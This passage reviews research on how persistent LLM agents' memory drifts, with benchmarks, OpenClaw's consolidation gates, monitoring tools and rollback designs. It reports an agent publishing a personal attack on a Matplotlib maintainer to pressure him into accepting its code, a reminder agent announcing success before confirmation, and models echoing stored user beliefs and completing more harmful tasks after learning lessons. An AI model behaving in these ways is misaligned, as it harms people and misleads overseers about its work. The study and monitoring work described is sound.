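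The way a conversation is presented also affects the rate. When the researchers gave the model the full conversation as a set of memories, the rate on moral questions rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. Replacing Mem0's extracted statements with a summary of both speakers lowered the rate from 41.0% to 12.8% without reducing accuracy on a separate test of recall. This is encouraging for consolidation, but Bensal and colleagues expect such summaries to get worse as conversations accumulate, because their version had no way to reconcile old claims with new ones.

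Other tests show that memory can harm factual answers more seriously. In *MemSyco-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of factual questions correctly without memory, 61.7% with the full past dialogue, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven memory systems. Most of the loss therefore came from having the user's opinion present, not from how a memory system had processed it. Asking the model "Are you sure?" without giving it new evidence lowered its average score across the benchmark by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that most models endorsed stored user beliefs in nearly all of its test cases, and did so substantially less often with memory switched off.

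### Instructions that an agent can edit

An agent that loads the sentence "I am decisive" at the start of every session may well act on it at once, whereas writing it does not make a person decisive. Tallam (2026) therefore argues in *Layered Mutability* that a self-description works like a constitution, and that an agent able to edit it can change its own later behaviour. Restoring the old text may not undo the change, because the agent has stored memories while using the new one.

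Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini on five business decisions, such as whether to release an urgent software fix. The original self-description called for careful answers, and the edited one for quick, decisive answers. A second model scored how decisive the answers were.

| Self-description | Memory | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited version | 7.0 |
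| Original, restored | Built up under the edited version | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. But the memories came from simulated users who rewarded speed and confidence, and Tallam did not give those memories to an agent that had kept its original self-description, so the agent may have been following its users' preferences. Tallam, rather than the agent, also made the edit, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would write about itself.

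In early 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun caused harm while running with a self-description and little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, had rejected its code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent then published a personal attack to shame him into accepting the code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw and that its anonymous operator called the project a social experiment. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and describes sending the agent replies of five to ten words.

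The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. A copy of the file shows what the agent read, but not who wrote each line or when. The case is good evidence that an agent can do harm its operator didn't request, but it doesn't establish that the agent had rewritten its own rules or the file caused the attack.

### Is reflection the cause?

Much of this drift may come from causes other than reflection. Long contexts can make a model less reliable whatever they contain, and in several experiments, emails or users pushed the agent towards the behaviour that researchers then counted as drift.

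Arike and colleagues tested the effect of context length by replacing the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply on nearly every measure, even though the agents still faced pressure afterwards. Pressure wasn't necessary for drift, since three of the four models drifted after goal switching alone. When the researchers kept the portfolio but emptied the context, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase, so the cause was mostly the record of earlier actions. An agent normally loses that record when a session ends, so this kind of drift should end too, unless the memory store carries it into the next session.

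Zhao and colleagues ran a similar control for safety, in which they removed the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows the average share of harmful tasks that the five models carried out in this test.

| Benchmark | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowserART (web) | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench (household) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

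This is strong evidence that length doesn't explain the result. The control isn't perfect, because extra detail in the system instructions might affect a model differently from irrelevant text in its memory. Harmful requests during learning can't explain the result either, because the lessons came only from harmless tasks.

Bensal and colleagues come closest to isolating the rewriting step, because they compared extracted memories with the original conversations. Zhao and colleagues compared lessons with no memory at all, so their results can't show whether the raw episodes would have been as harmful as the lessons. In both studies the memories came from tasks or conversations, and neither study tested an agent that repeatedly rewrote its memory with no new work coming in.

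## How can drift be detected?

An operator can detect drift by running the same tasks with different versions of the agent's memory, or by comparing the stored claims with the facts. Watching ordinary output is not enough. For example, the upload agent delivers every file on time and gives the same clear reason for splitting it, whether or not its 10-megabyte rule is true.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tracked ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions and found that a reply can be well formed even when the agent has lost the exact value it should contain. Asking the agent about its own drift can also fail to reveal the problem, because the agent answers from the same memory store and models overlook some of their own errors.

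| Test | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same tasks, memory off | Whether the store helps overall | An extra run of every task | A store that has got worse but still beats having none |
| Same tasks, raw episodes instead of lessons | What the agent lost by writing lessons | Long inputs and kept transcripts | Mistakes already in the episodes |
| Same tasks, one entry removed | The effect of that entry | A full test per entry | Entries with duplicates, or that do harm only together |
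| Stored claims against the environment | How many claims are false or missing | Access to the true facts | Whether a false claim changes what the agent does |
| Repetition and range of topics | Whether the agent's writing is narrowing | Very little | False beliefs in fresh wording |
| Fixed questions at intervals | Changes in knowledge or behaviour | Writing and grading the questions | Anything the questions don't cover |

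Repetition measures, such as the Reflection Repetition Rate, are most useful as a cheap reason to run one of the other tests.

### Running the same tasks with a different memory

An average score can hide harm, since a memory that fixes 15 tasks and breaks 15 others leaves the average unchanged. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure two rates in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. *Gain* is the agent's success rate with memory on tasks it fails without memory, and *regression* is its failure rate with memory on tasks it solves without memory.

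A test for regression needs a control run without memory, because agents don't behave identically every time and a tester would otherwise blame memory for failures that happen anyway. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. The rate was 6.5% with stored lessons and 4.5% with lessons linked to their raw episodes.

A model also examined 355 failures across five memory methods, all on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It attributed 52% of the failures to a memory entry the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the rest.

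Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons and 90.2 with lessons linked to transcripts. A transcript can expose a false lesson. For example, under one rule from another memory method, ExpeL, a task involving a lamp was finished once the object sat beside the lit lamp, but the transcript behind the rule contradicted this. Reading transcripts may not account for the whole 3.2-point gain from links, though, because the agent with links also did better in runs where it never opened one, and its prompt differed too. Lee and colleagues built each memory once and froze it, so their study is a useful model for testing a memory store but doesn't provide evidence of drift over time.

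Removing an entry gives more specific information about its effect. In the island experiment, one agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this from its memory files, since a surviving copy could have hidden the effect. The average number of towers the agent built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals didn't change.

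Ordinary logs can't always replace this experiment. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that when an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, the outcomes don't determine what each one contributed. Suppose an agent always retrieves three memories and succeeds 60% of the time. The memories might contribute nothing, or the agent might succeed only 30% of the time without them, with each memory adding 10 percentage points. Removing one memory and leaving its place empty would help tell these cases apart.

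The agent may also receive a memory and not act on it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) therefore doesn't count a failed task as evidence that the memory did harm or that it had no effect.

### Checking what the store contains

A preprint from January 2026, *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, compares an agent's written beliefs with the true state of its environment. At each step t, it calculates the share of true facts that are missing or wrong in the agent's notes, D(t), and adds these up over the run:

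total drift = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T)

If the notes get two of ten facts wrong at each of five steps, the total is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The measure is sensible, but there is little evidence for the preprint's wider claims. The results are measured, not simulated, but they come from one small model, gemma-2b-it, on two simple text tasks. The preprint treats the agent's reasoning as coherent partly because its length stayed stable, but length is a poor measure of quality. It also reports that a longer context didn't reduce drift, but the drift came from changes the agent hadn't observed, so a longer record of its observations couldn't include them.

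Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AgingBench, does more to locate the fault. It plants facts in a long series of sessions, changes some of them, and asks about them at checkpoints. The agent reads its memory without changing it, and a program marks the answers against a key. The researchers then repeat the questions with parts of the system replaced:

1. The agent uses its own memory and its own search.
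2. A perfect search finds the relevant entries in the agent's memory.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages from the original sessions.

If accuracy were 50%, 65% and 90%, for example, better search would recover 15 points and better writing another 25. The last 10 points would be errors the model makes even when given the evidence. Zhu and colleagues treat these gaps as a guide to what needs repair, not a unique breakdown of causes. They also found that replacing the model that maintains a memory can make the memory lose facts it had kept, so an operator should test after a model upgrade as well as on a schedule.

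A low score can have causes other than a memory failure, so *MemAudit* (2026) first checks whether the task gave the agent any reason to bring up the missing fact and whether the simulated user ever disclosed it.

The best guide to using fixed questions to detect drift in behaviour is a study of changes to model weights, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan first checks that the questions show no difference between two samples from an unchanged model, and that they do show one after a known amount of harmful training. If the test finds no change, the tester must also state how large a change it could have missed. An operator could check questions for detecting memory drift in the same way, by testing one memory store twice and then testing a copy with a few false lessons planted in it.

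In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight had clearly shifted. In the main experiment, a reasoning model's answers looked normal even after training on data that was three-quarters harmful, and the change appeared only when Kaplan switched its reasoning off. The same might not happen with drift in memory, but the result is a good reason to test an agent at every reasoning setting it will use.

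### A worked test for nightly consolidation

Suppose an operator wants to know whether 30 nights of consolidation have made the upload agent worse. The operator saves the memory store on day 0 and again on day 30, then gives the agent 140 tasks in a copy of its working environment. A program grades each result. Some tasks, such as uploading a large report for a client who accepts only a single file, should expose likely false lessons.

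The agent attempts every task under four conditions:

- with the day-30 store
- with the day-0 store
- with no memory
- with the raw episodes from the 30 days and no lessons

The model, tools and settings stay the same. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the memory, and the operator keeps the test transcripts out of later consolidation so that the test doesn't affect the agent's memory.

The main comparison is between the day-0 store and the newer one. The run without memory shows whether the newer store is worse than having no memory, and the run with the raw episodes shows whether they still contain information that the agent's lessons lost. The operator should also test the day-0 store on day 0, because if its score has changed by day 30, something other than memory has changed.

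One run per task can mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a score based on single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. To calculate how many tasks are enough, we can use a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

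n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task with each store, and δ, set to 0.10, is the fall we want to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. σ² is the variance between runs of the same task with the same store, and ω² is the variance between tasks in the true difference between the stores.

If the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain success, σ² is 1/6. We can set ω² at 1/9, which assumes a correlation of one third between the two stores' success rates on individual tasks. (Miller gives 1/9 for a correlation of one half, but the formula then yields 1/12.) With five runs per task:

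n = 7.85 × (1/9 + 2/30) / 0.01 ≈ 140

| Runs per task with each store | Tasks needed | Total runs for two stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 349 | 698 |
| 3 | 175 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 114 | 2,280 |

Adding tasks uses fewer runs than repeating them, but someone has to write and grade the extra tasks. Under these assumptions, no number of repeats would make 80 tasks enough. The operator should replace the assumed variances with estimates from a pilot.

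The tasks also have to be substantially different from one another. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error. Bringing it back down to the original figure would take about nine times as many groups.

With 140 tasks and five runs each, the 95% margin of error for a change in the score is about 7 points. If the score falls from 78% to 68%, the true fall is probably between 3 and 17 points. If the score falls by only 4 points, the range runs from a 3-point gain to an 11-point fall, so the test has neither found a 10-point fall nor ruled one out.

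An operator who runs the test weekly will see about 1.3 false drops a year on average, even if nothing changes, so rerunning the test is worthwhile before acting on an alarming result.

If the fall in the score is real, the operator then needs to find its cause. Testing 200 memory entries one at a time would take another 140,000 runs. If one entry causes most of the fall, the operator can remove half the entries, see whether the score recovers, and keep halving the group that contains the problem. This takes about eight rounds, or 5,600 runs.

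The test's result applies to one agent's store, not to nightly consolidation in general, because another copy of the agent might drift differently. In the ARC-AGI Stream experiments, the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 7 points. With that much variation, a fair test of nightly consolidation would need about nine agents that consolidate and nine that don't.

### Systems that watch across sessions

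Full tests are expensive, so some developers monitor agents' logs between tests. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that reads up to 500 recent events from another agent's log. Fixed rules give each event an emotional label and an intensity. For example, a long delay might count as "frustration" at 0.9. The intensity halves every 12 hours by default. The program sorts the results into successes, opportunities and failures, then proposes changes to the agent's prompt and code. It can't alter the part of the prompt that defines the agent's core identity.

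Cruz tested this on an agent that set reminders. In all 12 cases, the agent announced success before the system had confirmed the reminder, and the average delay was 97 seconds. After the proposed changes, the agent made no early announcements and the delay fell to 8 seconds. This shows that VIGIL can find a fault that produces no error message, but it was one small test on an agent built for the test.

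Cruz's 2026 version of *VIGIL* monitors groups of agents across sessions. Cruz compared it with three other systems on 20 agents over seven episodes and repeated the test with three random seeds. Only VIGIL detected new kinds of failure, at episode 4. Another system, ARM, missed drift for five episodes. No system raised a false alarm, but even if all 20 agents had been healthy, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The three seeds add little evidence, because VIGIL's detection rules are deterministic and gave identical results for each seed.

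In a separate test on 100 records of coding agents, all 100 of VIGIL's proposed code changes ran successfully, which shows that the code was valid but not that it fixed the original problem. VIGIL also looks for trouble in the agent's behaviour, so it could easily miss the upload rule, because that rule produces a log full of successful deliveries.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a single score, the Agent Stability Index, that combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers over time, the choice of tools, agreement between agents and the rate of human intervention. A score of 1 means perfect stability. The method flags drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

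Rath reports that drift reduced task success from 87.3% to 50.6% across 847 simulated workflows. Because the study did not run actual agents, these figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

The index can also hide the failure of a single measure. No measure counts for more than 0.10 of the total, so if one fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be at least 0.90. The index also tracks stability rather than accuracy, so an agent that corrects a false belief can score lower than one that keeps repeating it.

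### Steering the agent or choosing an earlier version

An obvious response to a detected decline is to have another agent intervene. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) tested this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Their system, Pythia, used a Llama model to decide whether a clinical note recorded a symptom, then examined its errors and revised its own prompt. It did this for seven rounds using 200 notes, and the researchers checked each version of the prompt on another 200.

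Brain fog appeared in only 3% of the 200 notes, or about six. Pythia's sensitivity, the share of these cases it found, varied between zero and 100%. Even when it found none, its accuracy was 95% to 97%, because nearly all the notes were negative. Each case moved sensitivity by about 17 points, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

The table shows F1 scores on the second set of notes. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

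| Symptom | First version | Seventh version | With a guiding agent | Best past version, chosen afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain fog (3% of notes) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Cagan and colleagues conclude that instability was worse for rarer symptoms. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost more than chest pain.

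The guiding agent checked the score after each round and ordered a new direction if the score had not improved. For brain fog, this produced an F1 of 0.47 on the notes used for improvement and zero on the others. The likely reason is overfitting, since the agent gave the system more ways to exploit details of a handful of cases. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, says that intervention intensified the swings. The paper itself reports that intervention reduced them on the notes used for improvement, without a matching improvement on the others. For shortness of breath, the guided system did as well as any other.

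The alternative was a selector that let all seven rounds finish and then chose the version that scored best on the first set of notes. This avoided the collapse because a bad late version could no longer replace a better early one. But the selector chose the first version for all three symptoms, so it succeeded by discarding every later rewrite, including a better brain-fog prompt from round two that scored 0.44.

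An operator choosing among 30 nightly copies of a memory store would face the same difficulty, so they would need to test the chosen copy again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

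## How can changes to memory be bounded, traced and undone?

A change to memory is *bounded* if there are limits on its size, how often it can happen and how much confidence it can add to a belief. It is *traceable* if it is recorded with its source material, and *reversible* if an operator can undo it along with everything the agent later derived from it.

A memory store can have one of these properties without the others. If the upload agent's operator keeps nightly backups, restoring an old one removes the 10-megabyte rule. But the backup doesn't show that the rule came from a single timeout, and restoring it also discards every good note the agent has written since then.

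### One memory on its way through OpenClaw's gates

OpenClaw's public documentation describes the rules of its nightly sweep in enough detail to follow one memory through them. The steps below come from the documentation as of November 2026.

Suppose that after the timeout, the upload agent writes a line in its daily notes: "Server rejects files above 10 MB; split them." Over the next week, its user asks for several uploads, and the agent searches its memory before each one.

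The sweep takes transcripts only from interactive sessions. It leaves out timed jobs, helper agents, sessions of unknown type and the regular wake-ups that OpenClaw calls heartbeats, so that an agent can't treat its own idle activity as experience. It also removes recalled memories from the transcripts, so the agent can't relearn its own rules from them.

The software then scores the candidate. The values in the third column are invented for this example.

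| Signal | Weight | Value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance: how well the line matched the searches that returned it | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Frequency: how many short-term signals it has gathered | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.192 |
| Query diversity: how many different interactive searches returned it | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Recency | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Consolidation: how strongly it recurs over several days | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
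| Conceptual richness: how many concept tags it has for its length | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.787 |

A candidate must meet three minimums: a score, a number of recalls and a number of different queries. These minimums keep a passing remark from becoming permanent because of one night's mistake. The November text gives no default values. OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)*, the first version of the documentation from April 2026, lists a setting with a minimum score of 0.80, three recalls and three different queries. With those values, our candidate would have enough recalls and queries, but its score would be 0.013 too low.

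But the sweep's own "light" and "REM" phases have also found the line, and those hits give its score a small boost that fades with time. A boost of 0.02 would be enough for the line to pass the gate.

Next, the software rereads the line in the daily notes and skips it if it is stale or deleted, so a deleted claim cannot return from a cached copy. The software also removes any candidate whose recorded origin is "untrusted" or "system", however often it has been recalled. This protects against text planted by outsiders, such as a web page whose contents an agent stores and acts on weeks later.

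A model without tools then compares the candidate with the long-term file, MEMORY.md, and decides whether to add it, merge it with an existing entry or use it to replace one. The model returns only this decision, and ordinary software writes the entry from the sourced line, keeping at most about 160 tokens and leaving other annotated entries unchanged. This limits the repeated paraphrasing that removed details and conditions in the rewriting experiments.

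The software accepts the new file only if it

- keeps at least 75% of the earlier entries
- gives the source file and line numbers for every promoted candidate
- stays within a size limit
- has the expected structure.

The 25% limit on lost entries protects against sudden collapse. It would probably have blocked the update in which GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one routine. The source lines record where the rule came from, so a person who doubts it can open the note behind it.

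Finally, the software saves the previous version of MEMORY.md before changing it, and lists the additions, merges and replacements in the diary, DREAMS.md. The operator can therefore see what a sweep changed and recover the old text.

### What the gates let through

The false upload rule passes all these checks. It comes from an interactive session, has a real source line and fits within the limits. The agent also keeps finding it useful.

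None of the six signals measures whether a claim is true. Relevance, frequency and query diversity make up 0.69 of the score (0.85 in the April version), and they depend largely on what the agent searches for. Once the rule is in MEMORY.md, the agent plans its uploads around file size and is more likely to search for notes about splitting. The rule prompts these searches, even though they are genuine and interactive.

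Evidence against a false rule is harder to get into MEMORY.md. Suppose the agent successfully sends a 40-megabyte file in one piece and writes this down. Until a search returns the new note, its relevance and query diversity are zero, and the other four signals can add up to at most 0.55. The note also fails the recall gate. Since the model receives only candidates that have passed the gates, this note can't replace the false rule until the agent has searched for it several times. The user can correct MEMORY.md directly, but has to know that it is wrong.

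Claims can still enter or return to memory in other ways. The software can strip out recalled text because it marked that text when inserting it, but it may not recognise the same claim when the agent rephrases it. OpenClaw accepts candidates that the agent derived itself as well as those from its owner. The transcript of a split upload is an interactive session with a true record of success, so the sweep can infer the same rule from it again after someone has deleted the original.

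The limit on lost entries applies to each rewrite separately, so a store that loses a quarter of its entries every night keeps only 24% of them after five nights. Candidates can also still be added after failing the checks. If the model is unavailable or its rewrite fails, the software uses an older method that adds promoted entries to the end of the file.

### How the rules changed during 2026

In April, OpenClaw's developers deliberately strengthened the feedback to fix a problem with the score. Memories that came up repeatedly in dreaming, but that nobody had searched for, were staying just below the threshold. In release 2026.4.12, the developers raised the boost from dreaming enough for such memories to pass after several days. A memory could then become permanent largely because the sweep had kept returning to it.

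The same release also prevented the dreaming process from reading transcripts of its own diary-writing and kept dream reports out of the material that feeds short-term recall. A later April release moved the output of the light and REM phases into separate files by default, according to realvco's summary, *v2026.4.15*.

The path that the April release opened may have narrowed since then. In OpenClaw's July documentation, query diversity is the number of different combinations of query and day, so the same question on three days could count three times. The November version counts only distinct interactive queries. If the query gate uses this newer count, a memory that appears only in dreams can't pass it, no matter how large the boost is.

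Until the summer, dreaming, OpenClaw's idle reflection loop, was off unless a user turned it on. The change that made it on by default also introduced provenance checks, according to the August release notes, *v2026.8.1*. Pairing the two makes sense, but the checks cover only newly tracked material, and older files keep their existing classification. Many users never change default settings, so some now have a loop running that they didn't knowingly start.

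Other changes added some safeguards and removed others. In July, the sweep could only add entries to MEMORY.md, and it worked from transcripts with sensitive content removed. By November, it could merge and replace entries, so it needed a limit on losses. It also no longer masked secrets in transcripts.

The July text also describes a *shadow trial*, which compares answers given with and without a candidate memory. A harmful result rejects the candidate for that round of scoring, while a helpful one adds a small boost. This comes closer to testing a lesson than anything in the score. But the trial existed only as a report for quality testing, and the November text doesn't mention it.

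### A separate store for review

Anthropic's dreaming for Claude agents has a simpler way to make changes reversible. Each dream writes to a new memory store and leaves the original unchanged. According to Anthropic's launch post, developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect.

The operator can restore the original store without losing later work only until the agent starts to use the new one. Suppose the operator adopts a new store that contains a false lesson, and the agent adds 50 notes over the next week. Restoring the original store would lose all 50, while deleting only the lesson from the new store would keep them all, including any based on the lesson. To remove just those notes, the operator would need to know which ones came from sessions that had loaded the lesson and used it.

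Review also works only if the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. The sentence "This server rejects files above 10 MB" looks reasonable to a person who has never seen the server's logs, and a reviewer who opens the source transcript will find a real timeout that seems to support it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to ask the client, check the server's records or send a large file.

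Anthropic reports in its launch post that Harvey, which makes legal software, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming. The post doesn't include the starting rate. It also leaves out whether anyone reviewed the new memories, so the figure isn't evidence for or against review as a safeguard.

### Checking new claims against old ones

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a stricter design called SSGM, for Stability and Safety-Governed Memory. It puts software between the agent and its memory, so the agent can't freely read or write to it.

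A *write gate* compares each proposed change, ΔM, with a set of protected core facts, M_core. It rejects the change if the two contradict each other:

reject ΔM if ΔM and M_core cannot both be true

A *read gate* returns a memory only if the user has permission to see it and the memory is fresh enough. The design also calls for a cryptographic signature that shows which source a memory came from. For freshness, the paper suggests the formula

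w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how quickly memories fade, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a memory that has gone unused for 30 days has a freshness of 0.37. A false lesson that the agent retrieves every day never falls below 0.97, because each retrieval resets the clock.

The upload rule would also pass the write gate unless it contradicted a core fact. If the rule had become a core fact, the gate would reject the correction. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem, in which an agent rejects a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one.

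The third part of the design is a log of raw observations that nobody can alter. At intervals, the system uses this log to correct the working memory. The paper supports the idea with a theorem. If each consolidation adds an error of at most ε, the error after T steps is at most T × ε. If the system also corrects the memory every N steps, the error stays below

N × ε + whatever error remains after a correction

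If ε is 0.01 and memory is consolidated nightly, the upper limit on error after a year is 3.65 without corrections and 0.07 plus the remainder with weekly corrections. But the paper measures error by comparing embeddings, on a scale that can't go above 2, so the limit without corrections is uninformative after 200 nights. An upper limit also doesn't show that memory without corrections actually gets worse at that rate.

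The theorem assumes that each correction leaves only a small, fixed error, but it is unclear whether a model can correct its memory that reliably. A model that rereads the log of a timeout followed by successful split uploads may well write the same false rule again. The paper presents SSGM as a set of design principles and proposes three hypotheses for others to test, including that the gates will limit drift and that they will slow down writing.

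### Withdrawing the conclusions of a mistake

The paper calls its write gate a *truth maintenance system*, but the original system of that name, described by the computer scientist Jon Doyle in 1979, was more ambitious. It stored each belief with the reasons for it. A belief was "in" while at least one of its reasons held, and "out" otherwise. When a reason failed, the program found any other beliefs that had lost their support and marked them "out" too.

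Suppose the upload agent had misread the timeout and recorded it as a refusal. Its memory might then look like this, where O stands for an observation and C for a conclusion:

O1 → C1 → C2 → C3 ← O2

O3 → C4

| Item | Content | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O1 | The server refused a 40 MB file | Observation |
| O2 | The client needs reports by 5 p.m. | Observation |
| O3 | The client's email system blocks attachments above 10 MB | Observation |
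| C1 | The server rejects files above 10 MB | O1 |
| C2 | Split large files before uploading them | C1 |
| C3 | Start large uploads by 4 p.m., because splitting takes time | C2 and O2 |
| C4 | Never email this client a file above 10 MB | O3 |

If the operator finds that the server was only restarting and retracts O1, C1 loses its only reason and is removed, along with C2 and C3. C4 stays, although it looks much like C1, because it is based on a different observation. Deleting every entry that mentions "10 MB" would have removed both. If the server's manual had also stated a limit, C1 would have had a second reason and would have stayed too.

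Doyle's method doesn't allow beliefs to support each other in a circle. Suppose that during an idle loop the agent tries to count each successful split upload as support for C1. It split the file only because of C2, which rests on C1. If the memory records that connection, the upload can't serve as a reason for C1. The system also keeps beliefs that are "out", so it can restore them if their reasons hold again.

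A related theory deals with the choice of which belief to give up. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of rules for rational changes of belief, now called AGM after their initials. They treat a person's beliefs as a set K that includes everything those beliefs logically imply. *Expansion*, K + p, adds a claim p. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, gives up p and as little else as possible. *Revision*, K * p, adds p and keeps the set consistent. Revision by p amounts to giving up "not p" first and then adding p:

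K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

Suppose the agent believes that the server rejects files above 10 MB and that a report is 40 MB, but the server accepts the report. The agent has to give up at least one belief, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM requires a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief, called *epistemic entrenchment*. If the agent ranks beliefs by how often it has used them, it will keep the rule and conclude that it was wrong about the report's size.

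AGM also requires a reasoner to accept the new claim when it revises its beliefs, whereas SSGM's write gate rejects any new claim that conflicts with a core fact. Neither policy is always right, because some new claims are mistaken and some core facts are out of date.

### Why free text makes this hard

Doyle's program recorded the reasons for each belief as it made each inference. A language model reads thousands of words at once before writing a sentence, and the source it cites may not be what led it to write that sentence. OpenClaw's source lines, for instance, identify the daily note that a memory came from, but they don't show whether an earlier memory shaped that note.

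An operator could cautiously treat everything in the model's context as a reason for whatever it wrote. But a preloaded rule is in every context, so retracting it would withdraw nearly everything the agent learned afterwards. If the operator instead records only the sources the model cites, some connections will be missing. If 90% of connections are recorded, the chance of tracing a lesson back to a mistake three steps earlier is 0.9³, or about 73%.

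Contradictions are also harder to find in prose. "Always split large files" and "the 40 MB report went through whole" don't formally contradict each other, because splitting might be wise even where it isn't necessary. One sentence can contain two claims with different sources, so withdrawing one means rewriting the sentence. Most lessons are generalisations, which evidence can make more or less likely but can't prove. If one of five supporting episodes turns out to be mistaken, the lesson should usually become weaker rather than disappear, which Doyle's two labels can't represent.

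A practical compromise is to track connections only where the software can observe them. It can log which memory entries it loaded before each action, which files a consolidation run read, and which entries that run changed. These logs narrow down what the operator has to check, though they don't identify the reasons for a belief.

### Forgetting and rolling back

The "memory forget" command in OpenClaw's August release lets a user choose a session, a participant or an automated source and preview what the software would remove. The software then deletes the memories it can trace to that choice and stops later sweeps from rereading the selected session, because they could otherwise recover the deleted lesson from its transcript.

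OpenClaw also lists what the command may leave behind: the original transcript, older notes with no recorded origin, other agents' memories, text that somebody wrote directly into a file, exports and backups. The same release notes include fixes for bugs in which forgotten content returned, survived consolidation or remained in the consolidation history. Deletion was evidently difficult to get right even in software that tracks where its memories come from.

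Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo the actions the agent took based on that memory. OpenClaw lets users rewind a conversation to an earlier message, but this leaves changed files and sent messages as they are. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of rollback: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a partly completed task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. They consider the last kind the most important and the rarest.

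A survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions lists which memory operations each work dealt with. A work could count under more than one operation.

| Operation | Works | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve | 269 | 62% |
| Write | 200 | 46% |
| Update | 127 | 29% |
| Audit | 88 | 20% |
| Forget | 66 | 15% |
| Roll back | 27 | 6% |

None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after a memory had been corrupted, or what it required. The true imbalance may be larger than the table suggests, because Ding and colleagues specifically searched for work on governing memory, including rollback and deletion. They describe the counts as estimates, not a census of the field. The counts also cover only publications, but developers have used backups and version histories for decades and can apply them to memory files without writing a paper.

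The survey adds two requirements. Deleting a memory should also delete its summaries, embeddings and other copies. Making a memory fade over time doesn't achieve this, because the right search can still retrieve it. When an agent acts, the software also has to record which memories supported the action, because that information will no longer be available by the time someone discovers a mistake.

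This record is more valuable because outsiders can plant text in the agent's memory. Such text can affect the agent long after the session in which it was planted, so checking the current conversation won't reveal it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Experiments have tested a few of these ideas, though mostly in other systems.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Adding and deleting entries without editing them | More accurate than free rewriting in the ARC-AGI Stream tests |
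| Linking lessons to their transcripts | Slightly better results than lessons without links, but the agents' prompts differed too |
| Going back to the best earlier version | Avoided collapse in a small hospital study, which tested prompts and not memory |
| Recall thresholds, bar on untrusted sources, 25% loss limit | OpenClaw's documentation describes them but gives no measurements |
| Separate store for review | Anthropic's launch post reports no comparison of reviewed and unreviewed stores |
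| SSGM's gates and corrections | A theorem that assumes the corrections work, and three proposed tests |

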